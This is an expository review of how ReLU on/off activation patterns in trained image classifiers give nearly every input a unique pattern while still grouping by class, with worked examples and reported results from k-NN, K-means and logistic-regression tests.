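# Class and concept clustering of ReLU activation patterns in trained classifiers

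## On/off patterns and how they are compared

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a neuron that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron is therefore either on (1) or off (0) for a given input, and the string of these states across the network is the input's *activation pattern*. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in networks trained to classify images, almost every image had a pattern that no other image in the dataset shared. Yet images of the same class had patterns close enough to one another for very simple algorithms to recover the class from the pattern alone.

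The two findings are compatible. Two 1,000-bit strings that differ in 30 places are distinct, but they are much closer than two that differ in 400. This does not explain why training produces small differences within classes and large ones between them, or show whether a network's accuracy depends on this.

### From a classifier to a string of bits

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, sums the products and adds a constant, its *bias*. The result is the neuron's *pre-activation*, z. A ReLU neuron outputs max(z, 0), while the neurons in the final layer output z itself as the class scores. The layers before the final one are called *hidden layers*.

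During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of labelled examples, the training data. Researchers hold back other labelled examples, the test data, to see how well the network does on inputs it wasn't trained on.

A neuron is usually defined as active, or on, if its pre-activation is greater than zero, and inactive, or off, if it is zero or less, as in *Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026). The states of one layer's neurons, in a fixed order, make up the *layer pattern*. Joining the layer patterns of all hidden layers end to end gives the whole-network pattern, which is a string of N bits for a network with N hidden neurons. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) treats this string as a corner of an N-dimensional cube.

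### One pattern, one affine function

Once the on/off states are fixed, nothing nonlinear remains in a ReLU network. An on neuron multiplies its pre-activation by 1 and an off neuron multiplies it by 0. Pérez-Corral and colleagues write this with a diagonal matrix D for each hidden layer, whose diagonal entries are the bits of the layer pattern. For two hidden layers, with weight matrices W₀, W₁, W₂ and biases b₀, b₁, b₂, the scores are

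f(x) = W₂D₂(W₁D₁(W₀x + b₀) + b₁) + b₂.

Multiplying out gives f(x) = Kx + c, where K = W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀ and c = W₂D₂W₁D₁b₀ + W₂D₂b₁ + b₂. K and c depend on x only through D₁ and D₂, so the network applies the same affine function (a matrix times the input plus a constant) to every input with the same whole-network pattern. The same holds for convolutional layers (described below), because a convolution is multiplication by a matrix with many repeated entries.

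The set of inputs that share a whole-network pattern is a *linear region*. *ReLU Code Space* (Shepeleva, Zellinger and colleagues, 2020) proves that each region is, up to its boundary, a polyhedron, which is a body with flat faces that may extend to infinity. It also states that, if the weights are free of special coincidences, two regions share a face exactly when their patterns differ in one position. N neurons could in principle produce 2^N patterns, but far fewer occur because many combinations of on and off are contradictory (Jamil, King and colleagues, 2022, *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*).

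Two inputs can have the same pattern in the last hidden layer but different patterns in earlier layers, so the network may apply different affine functions to them. Many experiments on class clustering use only a late layer, so inputs with the same pattern in those experiments are not necessarily in the same linear region.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that the distance between patterns should be meaningful. Switching one neuron leaves the rest of the computation as it was, so inputs with similar patterns should on average go through similar affine functions. This argument is plausible but unproven, and it assumes that no neuron has unusually large weights, since switching one such neuron could change the function more than switching fifty ordinary ones.

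The on/off pattern goes by many names, which makes the literature hard to search. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2014), an early source, calls it a "submask". Shepeleva and colleagues call it a "ReLU code", Jamil and colleagues a "bit vector", and He and colleagues a "neural code". *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) uses "binary encoding", and *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations* (2024) uses "On-Off pattern". Black and colleagues use "spline code" for the pattern of any run of consecutive layers. Two papers write −1 instead of 0 for off: *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which calls the string an "activation code", and *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is named after it. Using −1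 doesn't change which positions differ between two patterns.

### Hamming distance, with three neurons

The *Hamming distance* between two patterns is the number of positions at which they differ. Dividing it by the pattern length gives the *normalised Hamming distance*, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite everywhere) and can be compared across layers of different sizes.

A network small enough to work by hand shows both. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has one hidden layer of three ReLU neurons with pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₂ − 0.5. Four inputs give these patterns:

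| Input | (x₁, x₂) | Pre-activations | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7, 0.1, −0.3 | 110 |
| B | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 | 110 |
| C | (0.3, 0.9) | −0.6, 0.2, 0.4 | 011 |
| D | (0.1, 0.7) | −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 | 001 |

The pairwise Hamming distances follow, with the normalised values in brackets:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 (0.67) | 3 (1) |
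| B | 0 | 0 | 2 (0.67) | 3 (1) |
| C | 2 (0.67) | 2 (0.67) | 0 | 1 (0.33) |
| D | 3 (1) | 3 (1) | 1 (0.33) | 0 |

Inputs A and B form one group and share a pattern. Inputs C and D form another group; their patterns differ, but are closer to each other than to the pattern of A and B. In the networks that He and colleagues examined, inputs in the same group nearly always had different patterns, as C and D do. The *redundancy ratio* they measured, which is zero when every input has its own pattern, was close to zero in almost every setting.

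Suppose the network's output is the sum of the three neurons. For A and B the sum is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1), or 2x₁ − 1. For C it is x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5, and for D it is x₂ − 0.5. The functions for C and D differ by x₁ + x₂ − 1, the contribution of the one neuron that is on for C and off for D. This contribution is zero on the line where the two regions meet, so the output does not jump there. Only six of the eight on/off combinations occur in this network. The pattern 101, for instance, cannot occur because it requires both x₁ > x₂ > 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

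Hamming distance treats a neuron that is barely on the same as one far above zero, and it gives every neuron equal weight. In the example, lowering A's second coordinate from 0.2 to 0.05 turns the second neuron off and changes the pattern to 100, although A has hardly moved. The first neuron's output could grow tenfold without changing any bits.

The expected distance between two unrelated patterns depends on how often neurons are on. If every neuron is on for half of all inputs, independently of the others, two unrelated patterns differ in half their positions on average. If each is on for only a tenth of inputs, they differ in 18% of their positions on average (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A normalised distance of 0.18 would indicate strong similarity in the first network but none in the second. Evidence of class clustering therefore has to come from comparing same-class pairs with different-class pairs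 in the same layer of the same network.

### Choices that change what is measured

Hamming distances between activation patterns can measure rather different things in different papers, depending most basically on which layers are included. Srivastava and colleagues use only the penultimate layer (the last one before the class scores), reasoning that deeper layers encode more abstract properties and should relate more closely to the task. He and colleagues use every layer by default. Adding layers can separate inputs that shared a pattern but can't merge inputs whose patterns already differed, so a set of inputs has at least as many distinct patterns across the whole network as in any single layer. Adding layers also dilutes any grouping in the penultimate layer, because the other layers may group inputs differently.

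Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in most of this literature, require a second choice about what to count as a neuron. A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights at every position of the image. Each set is a channel, and its outputs form a map with one value per position. If every value counts as a neuron, the patterns become very large. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Jamil and colleagues (2022) record 17 layer patterns totaling about 6.3 million bits. The first four have 802,816 bits each, and the last three have 100,352 each.

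In a convolutional network, Hamming distance depends on where a feature appears in the image, which is a bigger problem than the length of the patterns. Suppose a channel responds to an eye and is on at ten positions. If the eye moves across the picture, those ten positions switch off and ten others switch on, so the Hamming distance grows by 20 even though the channel is responding to the same eye. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole patterns only in fully connected networks, which have no feature maps. For convolutional networks, it records the fraction of positions at which each channel is on and sums the absolute differences between these fractions, so moving the eye doesn't change the distance. The resulting record is no longer binary and doesn't show where in the image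 a channel was on.

Göring and colleagues divide each channel's map into a 2×2 grid and keep one bit per quarter, set by majority vote. This reduces a layer with 256 channels of 8×8 positions from 16,384 bits to 1,024. Whole-network patterns can still have tens of thousands of bits, and for some experiments they compress these to 2,048 bits with a random projection that approximately preserves the relative distances between patterns.

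A different way to shorten patterns is to keep only selected bits. In *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection*, Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2023) keep the 1,000 bits in each layer of ResNet-50 that have the strongest statistical association with the class labels in the training images. They compute normalised Hamming distances on those bits for both training and validation images. This tests whether a layer contains bits that separate two given classes, but it does not show that the full patterns group by class, because the labels were used to select the bits.

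ResNets consist of residual blocks, in which a short branch of layers computes a correction and the block adds it to its own input. One can record on/off states for the neurons inside the branch or after the addition. The two differ. For example, if a value of 2 enters the block and the correction is −0.5, the result is 1.5, which counts as on even though the branch lowered it. Göring and colleagues include both kinds of state in their whole-network pattern, since leaving out either would lose some of the on/off decisions. For their last-layer experiments, they use the states after the addition.

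Transformers, the design behind current language models, split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate set of neuron outputs for each one. Black and colleagues, working with the language model GPT-2, treat each token's pattern as a separate point, so they group words in context rather than whole texts. Göring and colleagues work with vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image, and join the patterns of all tokens into one long string. Each patch is then compared only with the patch in the same place, which means that an eye appearing in different places in two images is not matched. Transformers also contain attention, a step that mixes information between tokens in continuous proportions. Because attention has no on/off states, Pérez-Corral and colleagues record only the ReLU neurons in the feed-forward blocks between the attention steps. A pattern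 from a transformer is therefore always a partial record of the computation, and fixing it does not make the network affine.

### Neurons without a sharp off

Many recent networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function. GELU, a common choice, resembles a ReLU for large positive and large negative pre-activations but gives small negative outputs in between (about −0.16 for a pre-activation of −1), so the neuron is never quite off. Göring and colleagues define a neuron as on if its pre-activation is positive. For GELU, SiLU (a close relative) and tanh, the output has the same sign as the pre-activation. Softplus, another smooth function, always gives a positive output, so they propose using the sign of the pre-activation directly, but they have not tested this.

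For GELU networks, the patterns are still bits compared by Hamming distance, but they no longer correspond to linear regions, because two inputs with the same signs throughout the network do not go through a common affine function. Black and colleagues note that a strict treatment would replace each bit with a probability and blend the affine functions accordingly, though they use plain bits in their GPT-2 experiments. Göring and colleagues extend the idea further in vision transformers, where the last-layer pattern holds the signs of a residual sum to which no activation function is applied, so "on" means only "positive".

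### Tools and datasets

Four standard methods turn up repeatedly as tests of whether patterns group by class.

- *k-nearest neighbours* (k-NN) labels an input by majority vote among the k training inputs closest to it. With Hamming distance between patterns this is *pattern k-NN*, which often comes close to the accuracy of the network itself.
- *K-means* divides the inputs into K clusters around K centres without using labels; He and colleagues set K to the number of classes and bring in the labels only afterwards, to score the clusters.
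- *Logistic regression* learns a weight for every bit and predicts the class from the weighted sums.
- *t-SNE* draws the patterns as points on a plane, trying to keep near neighbours near.

Logistic regression can succeed by putting heavy weight on a few informative bits even when the patterns as a whole are scattered, so its success is weaker evidence of class clustering than that of pattern k-NN. The gaps between clusters in a t-SNE plot are a poor guide to the actual distances between patterns.

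Nearly all the experiments use a few image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, which are easy to classify. SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, in colour and 32 pixels square. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, some of them as similar as two species of snake.

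## Why nearly every input has its own pattern

The redundancy ratio of n inputs that occupy m distinct patterns is (n − m)/n. It counts the inputs left over after taking one from each pattern, so the share of inputs that have the same pattern as another input can be up to twice as large. For example, if 100 inputs include five pairs, each with its own shared pattern, and the other 90 inputs all have different patterns, the ratio is 0.05 even though 10% of the inputs share a pattern. The ratio would also be 0.05 if six inputs shared one pattern and the other 94 each had their own. The measure was introduced by He and colleagues, whose conclusion describes it as the proportion of examples that share a code. That description doesn't match their formula, but the error makes little difference when the ratio is near zero.

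They call the near-absence of shared patterns "determinism". They tested for it in VGG-18, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNeXt-26 and DenseNet-28 trained on MNIST, and in VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10. The ratio was almost zero in all of these standard convolutional networks.

Their small networks are more informative, because some had too few patterns for every input to have its own. The small networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. He and colleagues trained 115 MLPs on MNIST, with one hidden layer of 3 to 100 neurons, and 200 on CIFAR-10, with five hidden layers of 10 to 200 neurons each. On MNIST, the ratio fell from nearly 1 in the narrowest networks to almost 0 as the layer widened. On CIFAR-10, it was only about 0.1 for the training images and 0.04 for the test images in the narrowest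 networks, and also fell to almost 0 as the layers widened.

The ratio starts high on MNIST because the smallest networks have too few possible patterns for 60,000 training images. Three neurons have at most eight patterns, which puts the ratio above 0.9998. Ten neurons have at most 1,024, which still puts it above 0.98. A network needs at least 16 neurons to give every training image its own pattern. The narrowest CIFAR-10 network had 50 neurons across its five layers, so it had far more possible patterns than there were images.

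Other groups also found that nearly every input has its own pattern. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) report that fewer than 1% of images share a region with another image, even in simple networks trained on MNIST. Their simplest network had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. They thought this result unsurprising because so many regions are available. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists three groups that observed this, and adds the condition that the network be expressive enough.

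### Counting coincidences

Images can share a pattern even when there are more possible patterns than images. Sixteen neurons have 65,536 possible patterns, but if each of the 60,000 MNIST images received one at random, only about 40,000 different patterns would be used. This is because any two images can receive the same pattern, and 60,000 images form about 1.8 billion pairs.

If each neuron is on for half of all inputs, independently of the others, two images agree on one neuron with probability 1/2 and on all N neurons with probability 1/2^N. The expected number of coinciding pairs is therefore 1.8 billion divided by 2^N, which drops below one at N = 31. The ratio rounds to zero with fewer neurons. With 22, about 430 pairs coincide and the ratio is about 0.007.

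Neurons that rarely activate distinguish images less well, because they are usually off for both images in a pair. If a neuron is on for a fraction p of images, two unrelated images match on it with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 for p = 0.1. With N independent neurons of this kind, the expected number of matching pairs among 1.8 billion is 1.8 billion × 0.82^N, which falls below one at N = 108.

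| Share of inputs for which each neuron is on | Chance that two inputs match on one neuron | Independent neurons needed for less than one expected coincidence on MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 31 |
| 25% | 0.625 | 46 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 108 |
| 5% | 0.905 | 214 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 1,066 |

These are small numbers for a modern network. In most of the convolutional networks that He and colleagues trained on MNIST, the first layer alone has more than 5,000 on/off states. A larger dataset requires few extra neurons, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs of inputs. ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs require 40 balanced neurons, or 139 that are on a tenth of the time. Jamil and colleagues recorded 6.3 million states in ResNet-50.

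### Why real neurons do less than independent ones

Neurons in a trained network are not independent. Two neurons that are always on or off together produce no more patterns than one, and a neuron that never changes state adds none. He et al. cite earlier work by Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam in which a large proportion of the ReLUs in a trained network were either on for every training example or off for every one.

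Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, show how dependence between neurons affects the probability of a pattern. They assume that the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Fixing the on/off states in a given pattern makes every pre-activation an affine function of the input. Within each component of the mixture, the pre-activations are then jointly Gaussian, and the probability of the pattern is the probability that they all have the required signs. This probability depends on the covariances between neurons as well as on how often each one is on. When there are more hidden neurons than input dimensions, the covariance matrix does not have full rank, so some pre-activations are fixed combinations of others.

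Suppose two neurons are each on half the time and their pre-activations are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.8. They are then both on for about 40% of inputs, both off for another 40%, and in disagreement for the remaining 20%. Two unrelated inputs match on both neurons with probability 0.34, compared with 0.25 if the neurons were independent. Twenty such pairs, or 40 neurons, therefore distinguish inputs only as well as 31 independent neurons. Stronger correlations, and correlations among many neurons at once, further increase the number of neurons needed to tell inputs apart.

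The narrowest CIFAR-10 networks illustrate how large the effect can be. If their 50 neurons had been balanced and independent, the chance of any two of the 50,000 training images sharing a pattern would have been about one in a million. The measured ratio of about 0.1 means that there were about 5,000 more images than distinct patterns, so at least 5,000 of the 1.25 billion pairs of images shared a pattern. Eighteen balanced, independent neurons would produce about that many matching pairs. The networks lost the separation that another 32 such neurons would have provided because of correlation between neurons and because some neurons were nearly always in one state.

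Geometry cannot explain such losses in the one-layer MNIST networks. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the standard count for a single hidden layer of m neurons with n input dimensions. If the weights and biases are free of special coincidences, the number of regions is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. For m ≤ n the sum is 2^m, so every on/off combination occurs somewhere. MNIST images have 784 pixels and the widest of these networks had 100 neurons, so no combination was impossible. The training images could occupy at most 60,000 of about 10^30 regions, and which ones they occupied depended on how the neurons vary together over real digits.

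The "surprisingly few" in Hanin and Rolnick's title refers to deeper networks. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but they prove that under reasonable conditions the average number at random initialisation grows only like the number of neurons raised to the power n, the input dimension, whatever the depth. With hundreds of input dimensions, that is still far more regions than any dataset could fill.

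### Uniqueness before training

If counting explains why patterns are unique, an untrained network should also give nearly every input its own pattern. He et al. found that an untrained MLP already had a ratio of almost 0 on MNIST. Their explanation is that random weights cut the input space into random regions, and if these are small enough, nearly every image gets its own. Simple classifiers did poorly on the untrained network's patterns, so the patterns separated the images but did not arrange them usefully.

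The same effect causes problems in neural architecture search, the automated search for good network designs. Some search methods try to rank designs before training them. *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) does this partly by counting linear regions in randomly initialised networks. On a standard benchmark, the count had a rank correlation of 0.5 with test accuracy after training. But the number of distinct patterns in a batch of inputs cannot exceed the number of inputs. *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that with larger inputs or deeper networks, all designs approach this ceiling, so the count can no longer be used to rank them. Methods that rely on the count therefore use tiny inputs, such as images of 3×3 pixels.

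Peng and colleagues avoid the limit by comparing neurons rather than inputs in the same table of bits. For each neuron, they list the inputs that turn it on, then count the distinct lists, so the maximum score is the number of neurons. For one family of convolutional networks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on CIFAR-10. The on/off states of an untrained network evidently contain information about its design, but counting the inputs with unique patterns is a poor way to extract it.

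Training affects the ratio in small networks. He and colleagues trained MLPs of 40 to 60 neurons on between 10 and 60,000 MNIST images, and MLPs with 10 to 80 neurons per layer on between 10 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained on more images had a lower ratio, even on the test images. They suggest that a larger training set leads the network to divide the input space more finely. They also report that the ratio falls as training goes on. The MNIST networks started with a ratio near zero, so it must have risen early in training before it fell. In wide networks, these effects don't show up because the ratio stays close to zero throughout training.

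### Random inputs and the size of regions

He and colleagues found that random inputs often shared activation patterns in MLPs of 40, 50 and 60 neurons trained on MNIST. They drew the inputs uniformly from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, and the redundancy ratio was above 0.8. They proposed that random inputs share patterns more often than real digits do because training shrinks the regions near the data and leaves regions far away mostly unchanged.

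One experiment measured the width of a region as the length of the longest segment inside it along a random direction. The average width of the regions containing data, computed from 600 test images per network, was smaller for networks with more neurons per layer. In an MLP of 50 neurons, the widths were more concentrated after 500 epochs (passes through the training data) than after 10. At the end of training, they were more concentrated at low values for digits than for random inputs.

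He and colleagues go too far in saying that these results fully support the hypothesis. A more concentrated set of lengths is not necessarily a smaller one. Comparing digits with random inputs in a trained network also doesn't show that either kind of region changed during training.

The random inputs are also much closer to the origin than the digits, although He and colleagues regard the two sets as comparable in scale. Digit pixels run from 0 to 1, so a digit with 80 white pixels is about 9 units from the origin (the square root of 80), while no point in the ball of random inputs is more than 1 unit away. In 784 dimensions, a typical pixel value in the ball is only about 0.036, positive or negative. These inputs barely move a neuron's pre-activation away from its bias. A neuron whose bias is larger than about a tenth of the length of its weight vector will almost never switch, and if many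 neurons are like this, most random inputs will share patterns. That could produce a ratio above 0.8 even if regions do not shrink around the data. Random inputs at the same distance from the origin as the digits would be a fairer comparison.

Earlier evidence suggests that the regions around data are not small. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) followed closed paths through the input space of a trained MNIST network and counted how many neurons switched state along the way. On an ellipse through three training digits of different classes, neurons switched less often near the digits than between them. They also drew the boundaries of the last hidden layer on a flat slice of the input space, before and after training. After training, the training points lay where boundaries were sparse, so the regions around them were comparatively large.

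These findings may be compatible with those of He and colleagues, because the two groups mean different things by "away from the data". Novak and colleagues looked at blends of digits, where a classifier's output has to change, and He and colleagues looked at faint noise near the origin. Regions around digits could be larger than those between classes but smaller than those near the origin.

Measurements during training are also mixed. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions on whole planes through the origin and two MNIST training images. The count started at about half the square of the number of neurons (about 1,800 for a network of 60), then dipped slightly and recovered over 20 epochs. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) computed upper limits on the number of regions in a small sphere around each input in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*. They report that region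 boundaries tend to move away from the training points during training, which would enlarge the regions around those points.

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted regions on a plane through three images of different classes. In a network trained to represent images of the same class similarly, the count rose by 137% in the first ten epochs on MNIST and later declined slightly. Methods that use no labels and instead train the network to treat altered copies of an image alike mostly produced far fewer regions. One of them, SimCLR, ended with 4,297 regions and an accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 12,817 regions and 88.0% for an ordinary classifier.

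The hypothesis of He and colleagues predicts both a rising number of regions near the data and a steady number over the whole plane. But these results come from different networks and different slices, and the number near the data depends heavily on the training method, so the hypothesis remains open. The uniqueness of the patterns doesn't depend on it, because an untrained network's regions are already small enough to separate the digits.

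### Distinct patterns without classes

The redundancy ratio does not use the labels, so shuffling them among the images would not change it. Either uniqueness or class clustering can occur without the other. If each MNIST image received 1,000 random bits, every image would almost certainly have its own pattern, but any two would differ in about 500 positions, with a standard deviation of about 16, whether or not they showed the same digit. If instead all images of a digit shared one pattern and each digit had a different one, the clustering would be perfect and the ratio would be 0.9998. In all but the narrowest trained classifiers, nearly every input has its own pattern, as in the first case, although shared patterns become more common when the pattern comes from a single deep, narrow layer.

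Distinct patterns also don't imply that the network treats the inputs in importantly different ways. Sattelberg and colleagues tested this on four MNIST networks by clustering the affine functions that each network applied to the training images, separately for each of the ten class scores. For every test image, they replaced the network's own function for each score with the nearest cluster centre. With ten clusters per score, accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 92.3% in the 128-neuron network and from 99.1% to 96.6% in Inception-v3, a much larger convolutional network. ResNet-152's accuracy fell further, from 98.9% to 81.7%, and even 10,000 clusters per score raised it only to 93.8%. In the first two networks, at least, a few representative functions could replace thousands of distinct ones with little loss of accuracy.

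## How strongly patterns group by class

An invented example shows how thousands of inputs can all have different patterns and still group perfectly by class. Suppose 60,000 inputs fall into ten classes, and each class has a 1,000-bit template. Any two templates differ in 250 positions. Each input's pattern is a copy of its class's template in which each bit independently has a 5.3% chance of being flipped.

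Two patterns from the same class differ at a position when exactly one of them flipped there. This happens with probability 2 × 0.053 × 0.947, or about 0.1, so the patterns differ in about 100 of the 1,000 positions. Two patterns from different classes differ in about 300 positions: 225 of the 250 where their templates differ and 75 of the other 750. Both distances have a standard deviation of about 9.5.

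The chance that two same-class patterns agree at every position is 0.9^1000, or less than 1 in 10^45, and there are fewer than two billion pairs, so no two patterns match and the redundancy ratio is zero. But a pattern from another class would have to be 21 standard deviations closer than average to differ from a given pattern in at most 100 positions. Every nearest neighbour therefore has the right class, and pattern k-NN classifies every pattern correctly.

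Something like this also happens in real networks trained to produce distinct patterns. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* describes a label-free method that pushes the patterns of different images as far apart as possible while keeping those of altered copies of the same image close together. Nearest-neighbour search on the resulting patterns retrieved related CIFAR-10 images at least about as well as recent methods designed for retrieval.

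### What each test can establish

The most direct measure of class clustering is the gap between the average distance for different-class pairs and the average for same-class pairs. In the example it is 200 bits. But the gap can be small when a class contains several clusters. Suppose each class has five templates instead of one, as the digit 7 might if some people cross it and others don't, and all 50 templates differ from one another in 250 positions. Only a fifth of same-class pairs now share a template. The average same-class distance rises to 260 bits and the gap shrinks to 40, although every pattern's nearest neighbour is still from the same class.

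Neighbourhood purity detects this kind of grouping. It is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that belong to the same class as the input, averaged over all inputs. With ten equally common classes, purity would be about 0.1 if patterns were unrelated to class. In the five-template case it is 1.

Pattern k-NN also uses only neighbours, but it is more lenient because the right class only needs more votes than any other. With 15 neighbours and ten classes, four votes, just over a quarter, are enough if no other class has more than three. High k-NN accuracy therefore shows that classes group locally, but not whether each class forms one group or several.

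K-means is stricter because it succeeds only if the patterns of each class gather around a single centre and lie closer to that centre than to any other. With ten centres and 50 equally distant templates, most clusters would mix several classes. A poor result is harder to interpret than a good one, because K-means can also fail from unlucky starting centres.

Logistic regression needs only a few informative bits to classify patterns accurately. If ten of 1,000 bits encode the class, one bit per class, and the other 990 are random, it can still make no errors. k-NN does little better than guessing on the same patterns, because same-class patterns differ in 495 positions on average and different-class patterns in 497, with a standard deviation of about 16. High accuracy from logistic regression thus shows only that the classes are linearly separable. The accuracy must also be measured on test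 inputs, because with more bits than training inputs, logistic regression can usually fit any labels, even random ones.

| Invented case | Mean distance, same class | Mean distance, different class | k-NN | K-means | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One template per class | 100 | 300 | Perfect | Perfect, given good starting centres | Perfect |
| Five templates per class | 260 | 300 | Perfect | Poor | Perfect |
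| Ten class bits, 990 random bits | 495 | 497 | Slightly above chance | About chance | Perfect |

### Nearest neighbours against the whole network

The broadest evidence comes from Göring and colleagues, who compared pattern k-NN with the accuracy of 540 trained models in October 2026. The models covered three designs (fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and vision transformers), four activation functions, three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), five training-set sizes from 1,000 to 50,000 images, and three random starts for each combination. Of the 540 models, 135 used ReLUs.

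k-NN classified each test image by a vote among the 15 training images with the nearest last-layer patterns. In the fully connected networks, each pattern was a string of 1,024 bits, one per neuron in the last of six hidden layers. k-NN did not use the size of any neuron's output, earlier layers, or the network's own class scores. Its accuracy was still close to the network's in all three designs, with no systematic difference between activation functions or datasets. The models differed so much in training data and task difficulty that the match can't simply reflect both methods scoring nearly 100%.

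These networks were all fairly large, so to find out where k-NN stops matching the network, Göring and colleagues trained another 353 models on CIFAR-10 of varying width and depth, all with the smooth activation function SiLU. The fully connected ones had 1 to 12 hidden layers of 4 to 4,096 neurons. In shallow or narrow networks, k-NN on the last layer did clearly worse than the network. The gap fell below three percentage points once both width and depth were large enough. Göring and colleagues draw this boundary as a line on a plot of width against depth but give no exact coordinates.

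Some figures come from the check on the choice of k, which used three fully connected SiLU networks trained on SVHN, with 20,000 training images as possible neighbours and 5,000 test images.

| Neurons per layer | Hidden layers | Network accuracy | Pattern k-NN accuracy, k from 1 to 20 | Gap at k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 8 | 81.7% | 79.9–80.9% | 0.8 points |
| 1,024 | 8 | 82.6% | 77.0–78.0% | 4.6 points |
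| 1,024 | 10 | 83.0% | 82.3–82.6% | 0.4 points |

The choice of k hardly matters, but the effect of width is puzzling. At eight layers, the network with 1,024 neurons per layer has a much larger gap than the one with 256. This doesn't fit well with Göring and colleagues' claim that the gap shrinks steadily as networks get wider and deeper. That claim is about CIFAR-10, and results from three networks aren't enough to refute it. But the CIFAR-10 sweep had only one network for each combination of width and depth, so it is hard to know how much the gap varies between training runs.

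The results show that the patterns contain enough local class structure for k-NN to classify about as well as the network. They don't show that k-NN reproduces the network's decisions image by image, because two methods with similar error rates may get different images wrong. For example, two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images have the same error rate, but they agree on only 60% of images if they never get the same image wrong.

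### From digits to ImageNet in 2014

Srivastava and colleagues had run a similar comparison on MNIST twelve years earlier. They trained fully connected networks and applied pattern k-NN to the penultimate layer, choosing k on a separate validation set. The ReLU network made 161 errors on the 10,000 test images, and k-NN on its patterns made 158. That difference is too small to be meaningful, so the patterns did about as well as the network.

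They also tested two designs in which only the neuron with the largest pre-activation in each small group passes its value on. In a local winner-take-all (LWTA) network, each neuron has its own outgoing weights, while in a maxout network the neurons in a group share them. The pattern for both has a 1 for the neuron with the largest pre-activation in each group and a 0 for every other neuron, regardless of which pre-activations are above zero.

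| Network | Network errors on MNIST | Pattern k-NN errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 161 | 158 |
| LWTA | 142 | 154 |
| Maxout | 116 | 131 |
| Convolutional maxout | 52 | 65 |

For the fully connected maxout network, k-NN on the neurons' full values made 121 errors. So of the 15 extra errors that k-NN made on the patterns, five came with the switch from the network's output layer to k-NN, and ten came from discarding the sizes of the values.

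A t-SNE plot of the 1,000-bit ReLU patterns shows ten distinct clusters, one per digit. Some patterns are in the wrong cluster, such as 4s among the 9s, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute to images that the network misclassifies. If so, the patterns group partly by the class the network predicts, even when that class is wrong.

k-NN also worked better on patterns from more accurate networks. Srivastava and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 800 ReLUs from five random starts, with and without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to improve accuracy on new data. When they stopped the dropout networks at the same validation error as the others, k-NN did about equally well on both sets of patterns. Further training with dropout lowered the validation error and improved the k-NN results.

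On harder images the patterns lost more. The CIFAR experiments used maxout networks, and the table gives average error rates over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network itself | 9.94% | 34.49% |
| k-NN on activations (the winners' values) | 9.63% | 37.54% |
| k-NN on pre-activations (all neurons' values) | 10.11% | 41.37% |
| k-NN on patterns | 11.36% | 43.63% |

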